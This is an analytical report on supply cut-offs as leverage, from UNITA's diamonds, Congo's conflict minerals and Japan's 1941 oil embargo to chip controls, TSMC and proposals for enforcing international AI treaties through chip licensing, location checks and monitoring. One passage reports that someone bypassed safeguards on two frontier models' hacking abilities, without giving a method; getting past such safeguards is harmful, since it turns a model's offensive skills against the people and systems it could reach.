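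If Russia makes concessions, it will be very hard to attribute them to the chip controls, because these have operated alongside financial sanctions, limits on oil sales, Western weapons for Ukraine and Ukrainian strikes inside Russia. The Kremlin has reportedly proposed business deals with the United States as part of talks on ending the war and lifting sanctions, so it seems to value sanctions relief, but access to chips is only one part of what it would gain. In the concession model, C is very large because Russia would have to give up its aims in Ukraine, while L, the yearly loss from the chip controls, is fairly small because Russia has evaded them.

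## Resources that can be seized, and why chip factories differ

Russia got around the chip embargo against it mostly by buying through other countries, and it had no advanced chip industry within reach to capture. Other targets of cut-offs have had resources they could try to seize. Armed groups that lost the income from one mineral have fought over another, and Japan went to war for oil in 1941. The gain from seizing a resource depends on how well it works under a new owner. Gold mines and oil fields usually keep producing, but an advanced chip factory probably would not.

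### What makes a resource lootable

A lootable resource is one that an armed group can extract and sell with little skill or equipment. The usual example is alluvial diamonds, which rivers have washed out of the rock and left in gravel, where a miner can find them with a shovel and a sieve. Such deposits cover large stretches of land, as Rigterink notes in *Diamonds Rebels and Farmers* (2020), so a government can't easily guard them. The geographer Philippe Le Billon argued in 2001 that scattered resources far from the capital tend to sustain warlords, while a concentrated resource close to the capital gives rebels a reason to take over the state.

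Lootable resources seem to prolong wars. *A Closer Look at Oil, Diamonds, and Civil War* (Ross, 2006) tested several measures of resource wealth and found that only "contraband" (gemstones, timber and narcotics) was robustly linked to how long a war lasts. *The Spoils of Nature* (Lujala, 2010) found that conflicts last twice as long when resources lie inside the fighting zone. Oil and gas had this effect even where nobody had started producing them, so stolen income can't be the whole explanation.

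The link with the start of wars is less clear. *A Diamond Curse?* (Lujala, Gleditsch and Gilmore, 2005) found a strong association between alluvial diamonds and the outbreak of civil war, but its results were more mixed once it controlled for other causes.

### Angola's rebels and the diamond ban

UNITA, a rebel movement led by Jonas Savimbi, funded itself largely with Angola's diamonds in the 1990s. The UN Security Council's *Final Report of the Monitoring Mechanism on Angola Sanctions* (2000) puts the output of UNITA's mines in 1996 at about $800 million, two-thirds of the country's total, though foreign partners took a share. Around 100,000 miners worked for UNITA in groups, each with one soldier who collected half of the gravel.

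The Security Council banned arms and fuel sales to UNITA in 1993 and purchases of its diamonds in June 1998. It clearly required UNITA to honour the peace agreements it had signed in 1991 and 1994. But by the time of the diamond ban, UNITA had already left its richest mines with a stockpile worth perhaps $250 million, and the UN monitors concluded that the long warning had given it time to hide assets and rearm. Huawei used its sixteen months of warning in much the same way.

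UNITA's income then fell sharply. A UN panel estimated that it smuggled at least $300 million of diamonds in 1999 and $100 million in 2000, the Mail & Guardian reported. An earlier panel had found that UNITA was having more trouble selling diamonds and was paying more for weapons (United Nations, 2000). But a government offensive in September 1999 had also captured UNITA's headquarters and several of its diamond areas. The UN Security Council monitors had no doubt that the sanctions and the offensive together were hurting UNITA, but could not say how much the sanctions contributed.

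UNITA went back to guerrilla warfare instead of complying. It made peace only in 2002, after government troops killed Savimbi. The diamond ban was therefore better at denying UNITA resources than at forcing it to comply.

UNITA's mines also show that a resource becomes less lootable as the scale of production grows. Its largest operation depended on a foreign consortium for technical skills and on divers from South Africa and Namibia to strip the riverbed. When UNITA moved to a new region, it had trouble finding investors. A few men with sieves can mine without such help, but they don't earn enough to pay for an army with tanks.

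### Conflict minerals in eastern Congo

In July 2010 the US Congress tried to cut off the mineral income of armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act made companies listed in the United States investigate and disclose whether their tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold came from the conflict zone. Many companies stopped buying there. The Congolese government also banned small-scale mining in three provinces for six months. Official exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten fell steeply, but smugglers kept moving gold, which is much easier to hide.

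That difference affects how armed groups in the region tax each mineral. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) reports yearly data on 650 locations. When the price of coltan, the bulky ore of tantalum, rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram in 2000, armed groups settled at coltan mines, taxed the output and protected the miners. When the gold price rose later in the decade, the groups settled in the villages where miners' families lived and charged for work permits, because they could not see how much gold each miner had found.

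A group that expects to stay has a reason not to ruin the people it taxes. Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2021), in *On the Ends of the State*, studied a case where this expectation ended. In 2009 an army operation stopped the FDLR, a militia of Rwandan origin, from taxing villages it had controlled. The militia had collected about $500 a year in poll taxes from each village, six times what it made there by pillage. After the operation, its pillaging of those villages rose by 350 per cent, with no change elsewhere.

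*Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (Parker and Vadheim, 2017) predicted that the conflict-minerals law would have a similar effect. Groups that could no longer make money from tin or tantalum would stop protecting miners and start robbing them, or fight other groups for gold. The paper compared violence before and after July 2010 in territories the law did and did not target, using the locations of 659 mines and data up to 2012. *More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) repeated the test with 2,282 mines and three more years of data. *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues, 2026) extended it to 2022.

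| Study | Data to | Gold areas | Tin, tantalum and tungsten areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | 2012 | More battles | Battles shifted away; looting rose at least 143% across the targeted region |
| Stoop and colleagues | 2015 | Battles +44%, looting +51%, violence against civilians +28% | Weak evidence of less looting |
| Rockmore and colleagues | 2022 | Violent events 69% more likely, battles 102% | No measurable effect |

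The percentages for gold areas are for a territory with an average number of gold mines. In Stoop and colleagues' data, every ten gold mines raised the chance of a battle in a given month by 1.2 percentage points. The average targeted territory had 46.8 gold mines, so the chance rose by 5.6 points, a 44 per cent increase from 12.7 per cent before the law.

The studies use much of the same data, so they do not independently confirm one another. They allow for changes in mineral prices, but not for everything else that might have increased violence in the targeted area. Rebels were already strong there, and some of the fighting in the M23 uprising of 2012 may have had little to do with the law. Rockmore and colleagues also report that a 2024 study by Baik and others found less violence in tin, tantalum and tungsten areas. They object that Baik's team dated the law from 2014, when companies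 filed their first disclosures, although buyers had changed their behaviour in 2010. All the studies found more violence in gold areas, as one would expect if armed groups replaced lost income with a mineral that outsiders could not trace.

### When lost income leads to talks

Two studies of sanctions also suggest that the ability to switch income matters most. *When Do Sanctions on Terrorist Groups Work?* (Jo, Phillips and Alley, 2025) examined 80 groups under American financial sanctions and found a clear link between sanctions and fewer attacks in only four. None of the four had been well placed to change its sources of money. *Fighting the Hydra* (Radtke and Jo, 2018) reached a similar conclusion about 28 rebel groups under UN sanctions.

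Armed groups often harm civilians when they adapt to lost revenue. The Islamic State raised taxes in Syria when oil prices fell in 2014, according to Civil War Paths' *Armed Group Funding and Adaptation*. Urtuzuastigui and Koren argue in *Targeted Sanctions, Resource Substitution, and Violence against Civilians* (2024) that sanctioned groups may seize crops and livestock to make up for lost revenue. *A Call to Arms* (2026), which covers 187 rebel groups, finds that sanctions push groups towards recruiting children, who cost less than adult fighters.

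There is much less evidence that lost income leads rebels to negotiate. One example is Mozambique, where the rebel movement Renamo lost most of its South African support around 1990, had no diamond fields to replace it, and signed a peace agreement in 1992. But the government had lost Soviet support too, drought was starving both armies, and a UN fund paid for Renamo to become a political party, which gave it a new source of money if it complied.

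Negotiation also has drawbacks. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (2021), a revised version of the Congo study by Henn's team, found that rebels did not turn to plunder where the state negotiated with them instead of driving them out. But the deals damaged the state's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form.

### Japan's decision in 1941

Japan had been fighting in China for four years when it lost its oil supply. It produced about 7 per cent of the oil it used, according to Daniel Yergin's history of the industry, *The Prize*. About 80 per cent came from the United States and another 10 per cent from the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia.

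The United States reduced its supplies to Japan in stages. It restricted aviation fuel and the best scrap iron in July 1940, then all scrap iron that autumn, as Japanese troops entered northern Indochina. Japan tried to buy far more oil from the Dutch colonial government, but the talks failed in June 1941. When Japan moved into southern Indochina the next month, President Roosevelt froze its assets. Many historians think he meant to let some oil through, but American officials would not release the money to pay for it, and the freeze became a complete embargo, which Britain and the Dutch joined.

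The navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor that Japan's oil reserves would last about two years, or a year and a half if it went to war. By October he warned that the navy burned 400 tons of oil an hour. The United States was also building a much larger fleet, so each month of talks would worsen Japan's chances in a war. This resembles Fearon's case of a declining state that fights now because it will be weaker later.

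The United States wanted Japan to leave China as well as Indochina, which meant giving up what the Japanese army had spent four years fighting for. In November Japan offered to withdraw from southern Indochina in return for oil. American officials considered a three-month truce with limited supplies, but dropped the idea. On 26 November Secretary of State Cordell Hull instead asked Japan to withdraw all its forces from China and Indochina. The fleet that would attack Pearl Harbor had already sailed by then, though Japan could still have recalled it.

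Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, largely to stop the American fleet from interfering with its conquest of South-East Asia. Japanese paratroopers landed near Sumatra's main refineries in February 1942, and the Dutch surrendered in March. Retreating forces had wrecked many wells and refineries, but Japanese engineers repaired them quickly. Yergin puts East Indies production at about 65 million barrels in 1940, 26 million in 1942 and 50 million in 1943. Japan could use the oil fields it had captured but could not protect the shipping route home. American submarines sank its tankers, and by 1945 almost no oil was reaching Japan.

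Seizure adds a third option to the concession model. As before, the total cost of holding out is H = L/(r + s), and conceding saves p × H − C. Fighting for the resource saves q × H − W, where q is the chance of ending up with a usable supply and W is the cost of the war. Suppose H = 100, p = 0.9 and the supplier demands a lot, so C = 80. If q = 0.6 and W = 40, conceding saves 10 and seizure saves 20, so the target fights. If the resource would hardly work after capture and q is only 0.1, seizure is 30 worse than holding out, so the target concedes.

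In this model, a more painful cut-off makes both conceding and fighting more attractive to the target. A supplier that wants the target to concede rather than fight can demand less, as the Americans nearly did in November 1941.

### Whether fear of losing trade causes war

The political scientist Dale Copeland made Japan a central case in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). Liberals had long argued that trade keeps the peace because war would interrupt it, while realists argued that dependence gives a state a reason to seize what it needs. In Copeland's theory of trade expectations, either can happen, depending on what the dependent state expects. If it expects trade to continue, it has good reason to stay at peace. If it expects its partners to cut it off, it becomes more willing to fight, even while trade is still high.

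Many historians give the embargo a smaller role. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937, while the United States was still selling it oil. Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) traces the conflict to army officers who had concluded from the First World War that Japan must become self-sufficient. Their attempts made enemies of the countries that later cut Japan off. Eri Hotta's *Japan 1941* (2013) stresses that many leaders doubted Japan could win, but none wanted to take responsibility for backing down.

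Copeland can reply that the officers wanted self-sufficiency because they feared losing trade, but a theory that counts such long-standing fears as trade expectations is hard to disprove. The embargo explains the timing of Japan's attacks on the United States and the Dutch colonies much better than it explains why Japan was building an empire.

### What a conqueror can use

Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) found that ruthless occupiers could extract a great deal from modern industrial economies. Its cases included Nazi rule in Western Europe, Japan's colonies and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Industrial societies have more wealth to take, and the railways, police files and tax offices that keep them running also help an occupier control them. Workers mostly kept working because they needed wages and feared punishment.

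Stephen Brooks argued in *Producing Security* (2005) that this had become less true of the most advanced economies. Companies now spread production over many countries, so an invader captures only part of a supply chain. Foreign companies can withhold the rest, and skilled workers are less inventive under repression. Liberman's main cases date from a time when a conquered country contained much more of what its factories needed. The two arguments are therefore compatible, and which one applies depends on the product.

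| Resource | Skill needed | Outside inputs after capture | Ease of hiding | Useful life after capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil field | Engineers and trained crews | Spare parts, and tankers or pipelines | Very low | Decades |
| Alluvial diamond deposit | Very little | Almost none, except buyers | Low for the mine, very high for the stones | Until the gravel runs out |
| Advanced chip factory | Thousands of specialists | Constant supplies of chemicals, parts, software and machine servicing | None | Perhaps weeks without those supplies |
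| Delivered AI chip | Data-centre technicians and programmers | Electricity, cooling and spare parts | High for a few servers, low for a large cluster | Several years |

A finished chip is much easier to loot than the factory that made it. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms and cost roughly $300,000 when new, or about $2,300 a kilogram. That is nearly four times the peak price of coltan, but far below the price of UNITA's best diamonds, which sold for $300 a carat, or $1.5 million a kilogram. A government can also seize a foreign company's data centre on its own territory without fighting a war, and would then have working chips for several years.

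### Taiwan's factories as a target

TSMC's factories fit Brooks's argument unusually well. In 2022 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that an invader could not run them because they depend on a constant connection with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts, software and fault diagnosis. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the most advanced lithography machines.

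China would still gain something from capturing the factories. It has its own suppliers of many chemicals and simpler machines, so it might get some older production lines running again. Its toolmakers could take apart the most advanced ASML machines, which China has never been allowed to buy. But turning these gains into large numbers of AI chips would take years, and the engineers who knew the processes might have fled or might refuse to help.

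Beijing could also benefit from the damage to its rivals. Nvidia, Google and most other chip designers would lose their main manufacturer, though TSMC's plants in Arizona would reduce the loss. But the United States would keep the chips it already has. According to Epoch AI, 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone there, so the American stock would remain about seven times as large as China's until the chips began to wear out. The wider economic damage would fall more heavily on China, which Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

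In the 2021 article "Broken Nest", the American scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. The threat would reduce the economic gain China could expect from an invasion, but it could deter Beijing only if chips were important to its decision whether to invade. China has claimed Taiwan since 1949, almost four decades before TSMC was founded, and might invade even if it expected to lose the factories.

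### Do chip controls make a war more likely?

Copeland's theory gives some reason to think so. If China expects to lose its remaining access to advanced chips, it has less to gain from keeping the peace. People in Taiwan sometimes call TSMC a "silicon shield" because China's economy also needs its chips, but that protection weakens as Washington stops China from buying them. A Chinese government that thought AI would soon give the United States a lasting military advantage might also prefer to act before that happened, even if it could not use the factories. In 2022 Chen Wenling, an economist at a Chinese state think tank, said that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia, though she was not stating government policy.

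Supporters of the controls can answer that a country with less computing power is less able to win a war, and that free sales would let China stockpile chips before starting one. China also still has much to lose in a war, because the controls let TSMC and other Taiwanese companies sell it large numbers of ordinary chips. A complete cut-off would remove that reason for restraint.

Japan's leaders faced a deadline because their navy would have been unable to move once its oil ran out. Chinese data centres keep running without new chips, so Beijing faces no such deadline, which weakens the comparison. Beijing also turned away most of the H200s that Washington offered, which suggests it is not desperate for chips. It has responded to the controls with subsidies and mineral restrictions, and has not invaded Taiwan.

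That record covers only four years, and a war could still start for other reasons. But chips alone give China little reason to invade, since it would probably wreck the factories it wanted to capture. The controls are more likely to raise the risk indirectly, by making the destruction of TSMC less harmful to China than to its rivals. That danger will grow if China becomes able to make most of the chips it needs.

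### Taking knowledge without force

China can get much of what makes TSMC valuable without using military force. By 2019 more than 3,000 Taiwanese chip engineers had moved to mainland companies, according to Taiwan's *Business Weekly*. The most important was probably Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC, who became co-chief executive of SMIC in 2017 and led its work on more advanced processes. SMIC had earlier paid TSMC to settle two lawsuits over stolen trade secrets. Reuters reported in 2025 that the team that built the experimental lithography machine in Shenzhen included former ASML engineers.

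Governments find this kind of transfer hard to stop. Taiwan restricts recruitment by Chinese chip companies, and since October 2022 Americans have needed a licence to help make advanced chips in China. But engineers can take what they know across a border more easily than smugglers can take diamonds, and AI developers can even learn from a rival's model by querying it from abroad.

Hiring engineers has limits too. SMIC's processors are still years behind TSMC's despite Liang's experience, partly because SMIC lacks ASML's newest machines. Still, an engineer who moves for a higher salary is likely to be more useful than one who works under military occupation, and recruiting him does not risk destroying the factory.

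## Using chip supply to enforce AI agreements

The United States designed its chip controls to serve its own aims. Several proposals would instead make chip supply part of an international agreement on AI, under which states would keep their supply only if they accept and obey shared limits. No such agreement exists yet, but the proposals are detailed enough to compare with how targets responded to past cut-offs.

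### Who would lose supply, and how they could regain it

Some proposals measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that chips carry out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that would stop anyone from training a model with more than an agreed number of FLOP. Chips would need a permit, which a regulator or treaty body would renew periodically for operators that complied, perhaps automatically in normal times. The regulator or treaty body could refuse renewal if an operator broke the rules or moved its chips to a prohibited country. A company that hid shipments of chipmaking equipment could lose access to key components and face export controls.

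The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that thinks superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction, has drafted a full treaty that the United States and China would lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, from both American and Chinese inspectors according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

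Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to states outside the treaty. A state that joined could normally buy chips, but the United States and China would both have to approve sales of chipmaking machines, because a new member might build a chip industry and then leave.

A member that broke the limits could face closer monitoring, an order to give up hardware, and sanctions. As a last resort, other members could sabotage or bomb the facilities involved, but they would have to stop once the coalition certified that the banned work had ended. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

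*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) relies more on rewards. Member states would regulate their most capable AI systems, share the benefits with poorer members, and keep dangerous systems from non-members. The benefits could include cheap access to AI models, reserved computing capacity or cash. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of both chips and software. Most states willing to accept the rules could join, but O'Keefe does not describe how an expelled state could rejoin.

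Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give chip denial a narrower role in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They would keep chips from terrorist groups and small pariah states, but would deter a rival power from seeking dominance through AI by threatening sabotage, from cyberattacks on a training run to strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and argue that states will break any treaty not backed by a threat of force.

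| Proposal | Who loses supply | Trigger | What restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Chip operators and equipment suppliers | Breaking the training limit or hiding transfers | A renewed permit |
| Scher and colleagues | Non-members, and members that cheat or leave | Staying outside, a violation or withdrawal | Joining; any use of force ends when the banned work does |
| O'Keefe | Non-members and expelled members | Staying outside or breaking safety rules | Membership |
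| Hendrycks and colleagues | Terrorist groups and small pariah states | None needed | Not applicable; the aim is denial |

Under the first three plans, states would be told in advance which acts would lead to a chip cutoff, as Schelling advised. These plans mostly aim to deter violations rather than reverse them.

Enforcement looks weaker against the two strongest members, the United States and China. In MIRI's draft, they would form the executive council and decide by consensus, so either could apparently block a finding that it had broken the rules, although any member could still act alone on credible evidence. Cutting off chips would therefore work mainly against other countries, while the United States and China would restrain each other through inspections and the fear of sabotage.

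### Access that a supplier can withdraw

Suppliers can already revoke access to rented computing power. A built-in licence would give them similar control over chips that the customer owns. Each chip would count its calculations and, on reaching its licensed limit, stop or slow sharply until it received a new licence. Cryptography would ensure that only the licensing authority could issue one. Al Ramiah and colleagues call this offline licensing, because the operator can load the licence from a physical device without connecting the chip to the internet. Intel already sells processors with extra features that it can activate after delivery.

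A licence can prevent violations only if it allows a small number of operations. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, an H100 working at half its peak 8-bit speed performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in 30 days. A monthly licence for 390 chips would therefore cover a complete training run at the treaty's limit. With monthly licences, the authority could punish a violation by refusing the next licence, but it would need inspectors to prevent one.

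Location checks are simpler. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow down which country it is in. The check can reveal smuggling, but it does not show what the chip is computing or switch the chip off.

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification for exported AI chips within six months of becoming law. Sellers would have to report chips that turned up in the wrong place. Nvidia has opposed built-in off switches, arguing that hackers could exploit them. In December 2025, Reuters reported that the company had built location software that customers could choose to install.

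*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from usable now to speculative. Cloud companies' billing records and rough monitoring of electricity use are usable now. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power and network use with 95 per cent accuracy, at least when nobody is trying to hide it. Secure counters that measure a chip's computation still need research, although one design would use at most 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 per cent.

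Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. Developing secure counters could take 18 months to four years, and getting them into enough of the world's chips could take another four years. Scher and colleagues expect development to take two to five years but hope that engineers could then retrofit existing chips in one or two years. Both draw on the same 2024 report from CNAS, so their estimates are not independent. Until the hardware is ready, a treaty would depend on inspectors inside data centres.

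Ansari argues that treaty hardware need not be tamper-proof as long as inspectors can tell when someone has tried to tamper with it, as in nuclear verification. Persuading states to buy chips that a foreign government can disable may be harder. China had already questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in an earlier chip before it turned away most of the H200s that the US offered.

### What two withdrawals of service achieved

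In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services the unit used, but continued other work for the Israeli military.

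Before that decision, according to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the data, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of a data centre in the Netherlands. It did so within days of the August report and planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. There is no public evidence that it stopped the surveillance. Microsoft enforced its own rules, but the unit had seven weeks' warning and could turn to other suppliers.

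The satellite internet service Starlink is a useful comparison because it had no close rival. Russian forces in Ukraine had been using Starlink terminals without authorisation. In early February 2026, Starlink's owner, SpaceX, and the Ukrainian government introduced a list of approved terminals for Ukraine, and unlisted terminals stopped working there. Russian military bloggers complained of lost communications along the front.

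In mid-February Ukraine recaptured about 200 square kilometres in five days, according to an AFP analysis of data from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. The institute thought the attacks probably took advantage of the block. Russia's own restrictions on the messaging app Telegram that month may have added to the confusion. The block seems to have weakened Russian forces for a time, but Russia went on fighting and kept its demands.

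Russian units already had the terminals, as buyers of smuggled AI chips already have the chips. But the terminals were useless without SpaceX's service, while today's AI chips keep working without Nvidia's permission. Chips that needed a licence to keep working would be more like the terminals. Even then, Microsoft's experience suggests that a cut-off would have little effect unless other suppliers joined in.

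### Chips that a member already holds

Suppose a state leaves an agreement with 100,000 H100s in its own data centres. It uses all of them for one training run of 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at half of their peak 8-bit speed. Each chip then performs just under 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the run can reach

100,000 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Under an agreement like O'Keefe's, members could keep building larger models. Suppose their largest run takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the state leaves and doubles every six months, roughly the rate Ansari gives for recent years. The state could match the members' runs for almost two doublings, or about a year, before the cut-off began to hold it back. With twice as many chips, it could keep up for another six months.

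Renting chips would shorten the delay. If the state had rented half its 100,000 chips from other members, it would lose those at once and fall behind after about six months. If it had rented three-quarters of them, it would fall behind immediately.

Existing chip stocks are a more serious problem for a stricter treaty. The same 100,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft, in under three hours, so stopping further sales would make no difference. Scher and colleagues therefore propose monitoring every cluster of more than 16 H100s and making departing members give theirs up. A run at the limit would take two years on 16 H100s.

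To enforce this rule, the coalition would first have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

A state that leaves an AI agreement because it wants to build forbidden AI also has a strong reason to keep its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. If a departing state refused to give up its chips, the agreement would depend on force, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue. Scher and colleagues estimate that dismantling the world's AI chips and the factories that make them might give other states a decade or more to react to a violation. But it would end the useful services that run on those chips, and their draft agreement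 does not require it.

### Models that need less computation each year

Controlling chip supply also becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years. A developer could then train it in about a week on 16 H100s without reporting it to anyone. A single invention can also reduce the computation needed suddenly. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

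Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the limit regularly. This could work for some years, but if the limit keeps falling, the rules will eventually cover ordinary consumers' computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and would oppose such monitoring even if it were possible. They would instead restrict research into more efficient training. They argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so interviews and protection for whistleblowers could help detect violations.

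Research restrictions might slow the trend, but researchers are easier to hide than large data centres. A chip cut-off is also a weak punishment for a violation that needs few chips. The objection is most serious for a treaty meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of AI ability for decades. It matters less if the aim is only to keep members ahead of outsiders.

### Rival suppliers and self-interested ones

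O'Keefe accepts that his plan would be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry and stayed outside the agreement. Huawei's output is small compared with Nvidia's, but a small state that wanted 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 1 per cent of what Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Chinese developers are short of chips, so Beijing has few to spare now, but it could still supply a state it particularly wanted to help.

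MIRI's draft would make China a founding member so that outsiders have no major alternative chip supplier. This would work only if Beijing were willing to turn away potential customers and allies. Membership would also give China a veto over the rules, and the United States could not easily threaten it with a chip cut-off because China already makes some of its own chips.

Members would also have to trust suppliers that compete with them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a July 2026 dispute over reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others publicly defended open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed ones, argued the opposite in Washington. Each side had a commercial interest in its position, though either could be right about the security risks.

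Other governments could reasonably suspect similar motives if Washington cut off a country whose companies were catching up with American ones. O'Keefe suggests formal procedures to restrain powerful members from acting alone. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that their draft leaves out: American and Chinese officials could each hold a switch that shuts down the other's chip clusters, or chips could need approval from several governments to keep running. Shared control would make it harder for one supplier to favour its own companies. But if every government had to approve, any one of them could shut down the others' chips by refusing.

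### Frontier models and the reaction of friendly states

In June 2026 the US government gave its allies a reason to worry about their own access. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that someone had bypassed the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone.

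On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for the more specialised model. Foreign users regained access to the more widely used one on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. The order cut off access quickly, but the department had published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

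Woodward and Rogoyski expect such controls to drive friendly states to build their own AI capacity, drawing a parallel with satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Russia and China developed systems too, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe also had commercial reasons to build Galileo, so fear of a cut-off does not explain the whole investment.

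Leading AI models are harder to duplicate than a satellite system, because their cost keeps growing. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a leading model's final training run has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and will pass $1 billion by 2027. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for such models, and no other state has a credible path to independence. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects that CNAS tracks have a foreign partner, usually an American one. The European Union plans four or five sites with about 100,000 processors each, but will have to import the processors.

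Friendly states can prepare to run models more easily than they can prepare to train them. A government can run open-weight models on computers it controls for tens of millions of dollars, or at most a few hundred million. Nobody can switch those models off from abroad, though they may be weaker than closed models in some areas. In British and American government tests of hacking ability, the open-weight model Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of break-in in none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20 on average.

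Even so, some states accept conditions in return for chips. The United Arab Emirates agreed to American export terms and limits on its cooperation with China, and secured a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. Washington did not have to cut off the UAE's chip supply completely to get these concessions, which fits Drezner's argument that friendly states give way more readily. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends using chips to make similar deals with countries that could align with either the United States or China, but warns that excessive controls would shut American companies out of foreign markets.

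CNAS (2025) suggests supporting useful AI applications for partners, so they have less reason to want their own frontier computing power. O'Keefe raises the problem that benefits must be generous enough to attract members, but a state that receives chips or model weights could leave the agreement and keep them. Supporting applications through services that the supplier can withdraw would avoid that risk, but governments have had more reason to distrust such services since June 2026.

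Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated guarantees of access. A guarantee could limit withdrawals to named violations and require some notice, which would reassure members that intended to comply. But the notice would also give a state that planned to cheat time to prepare, as Huawei did in 2019.
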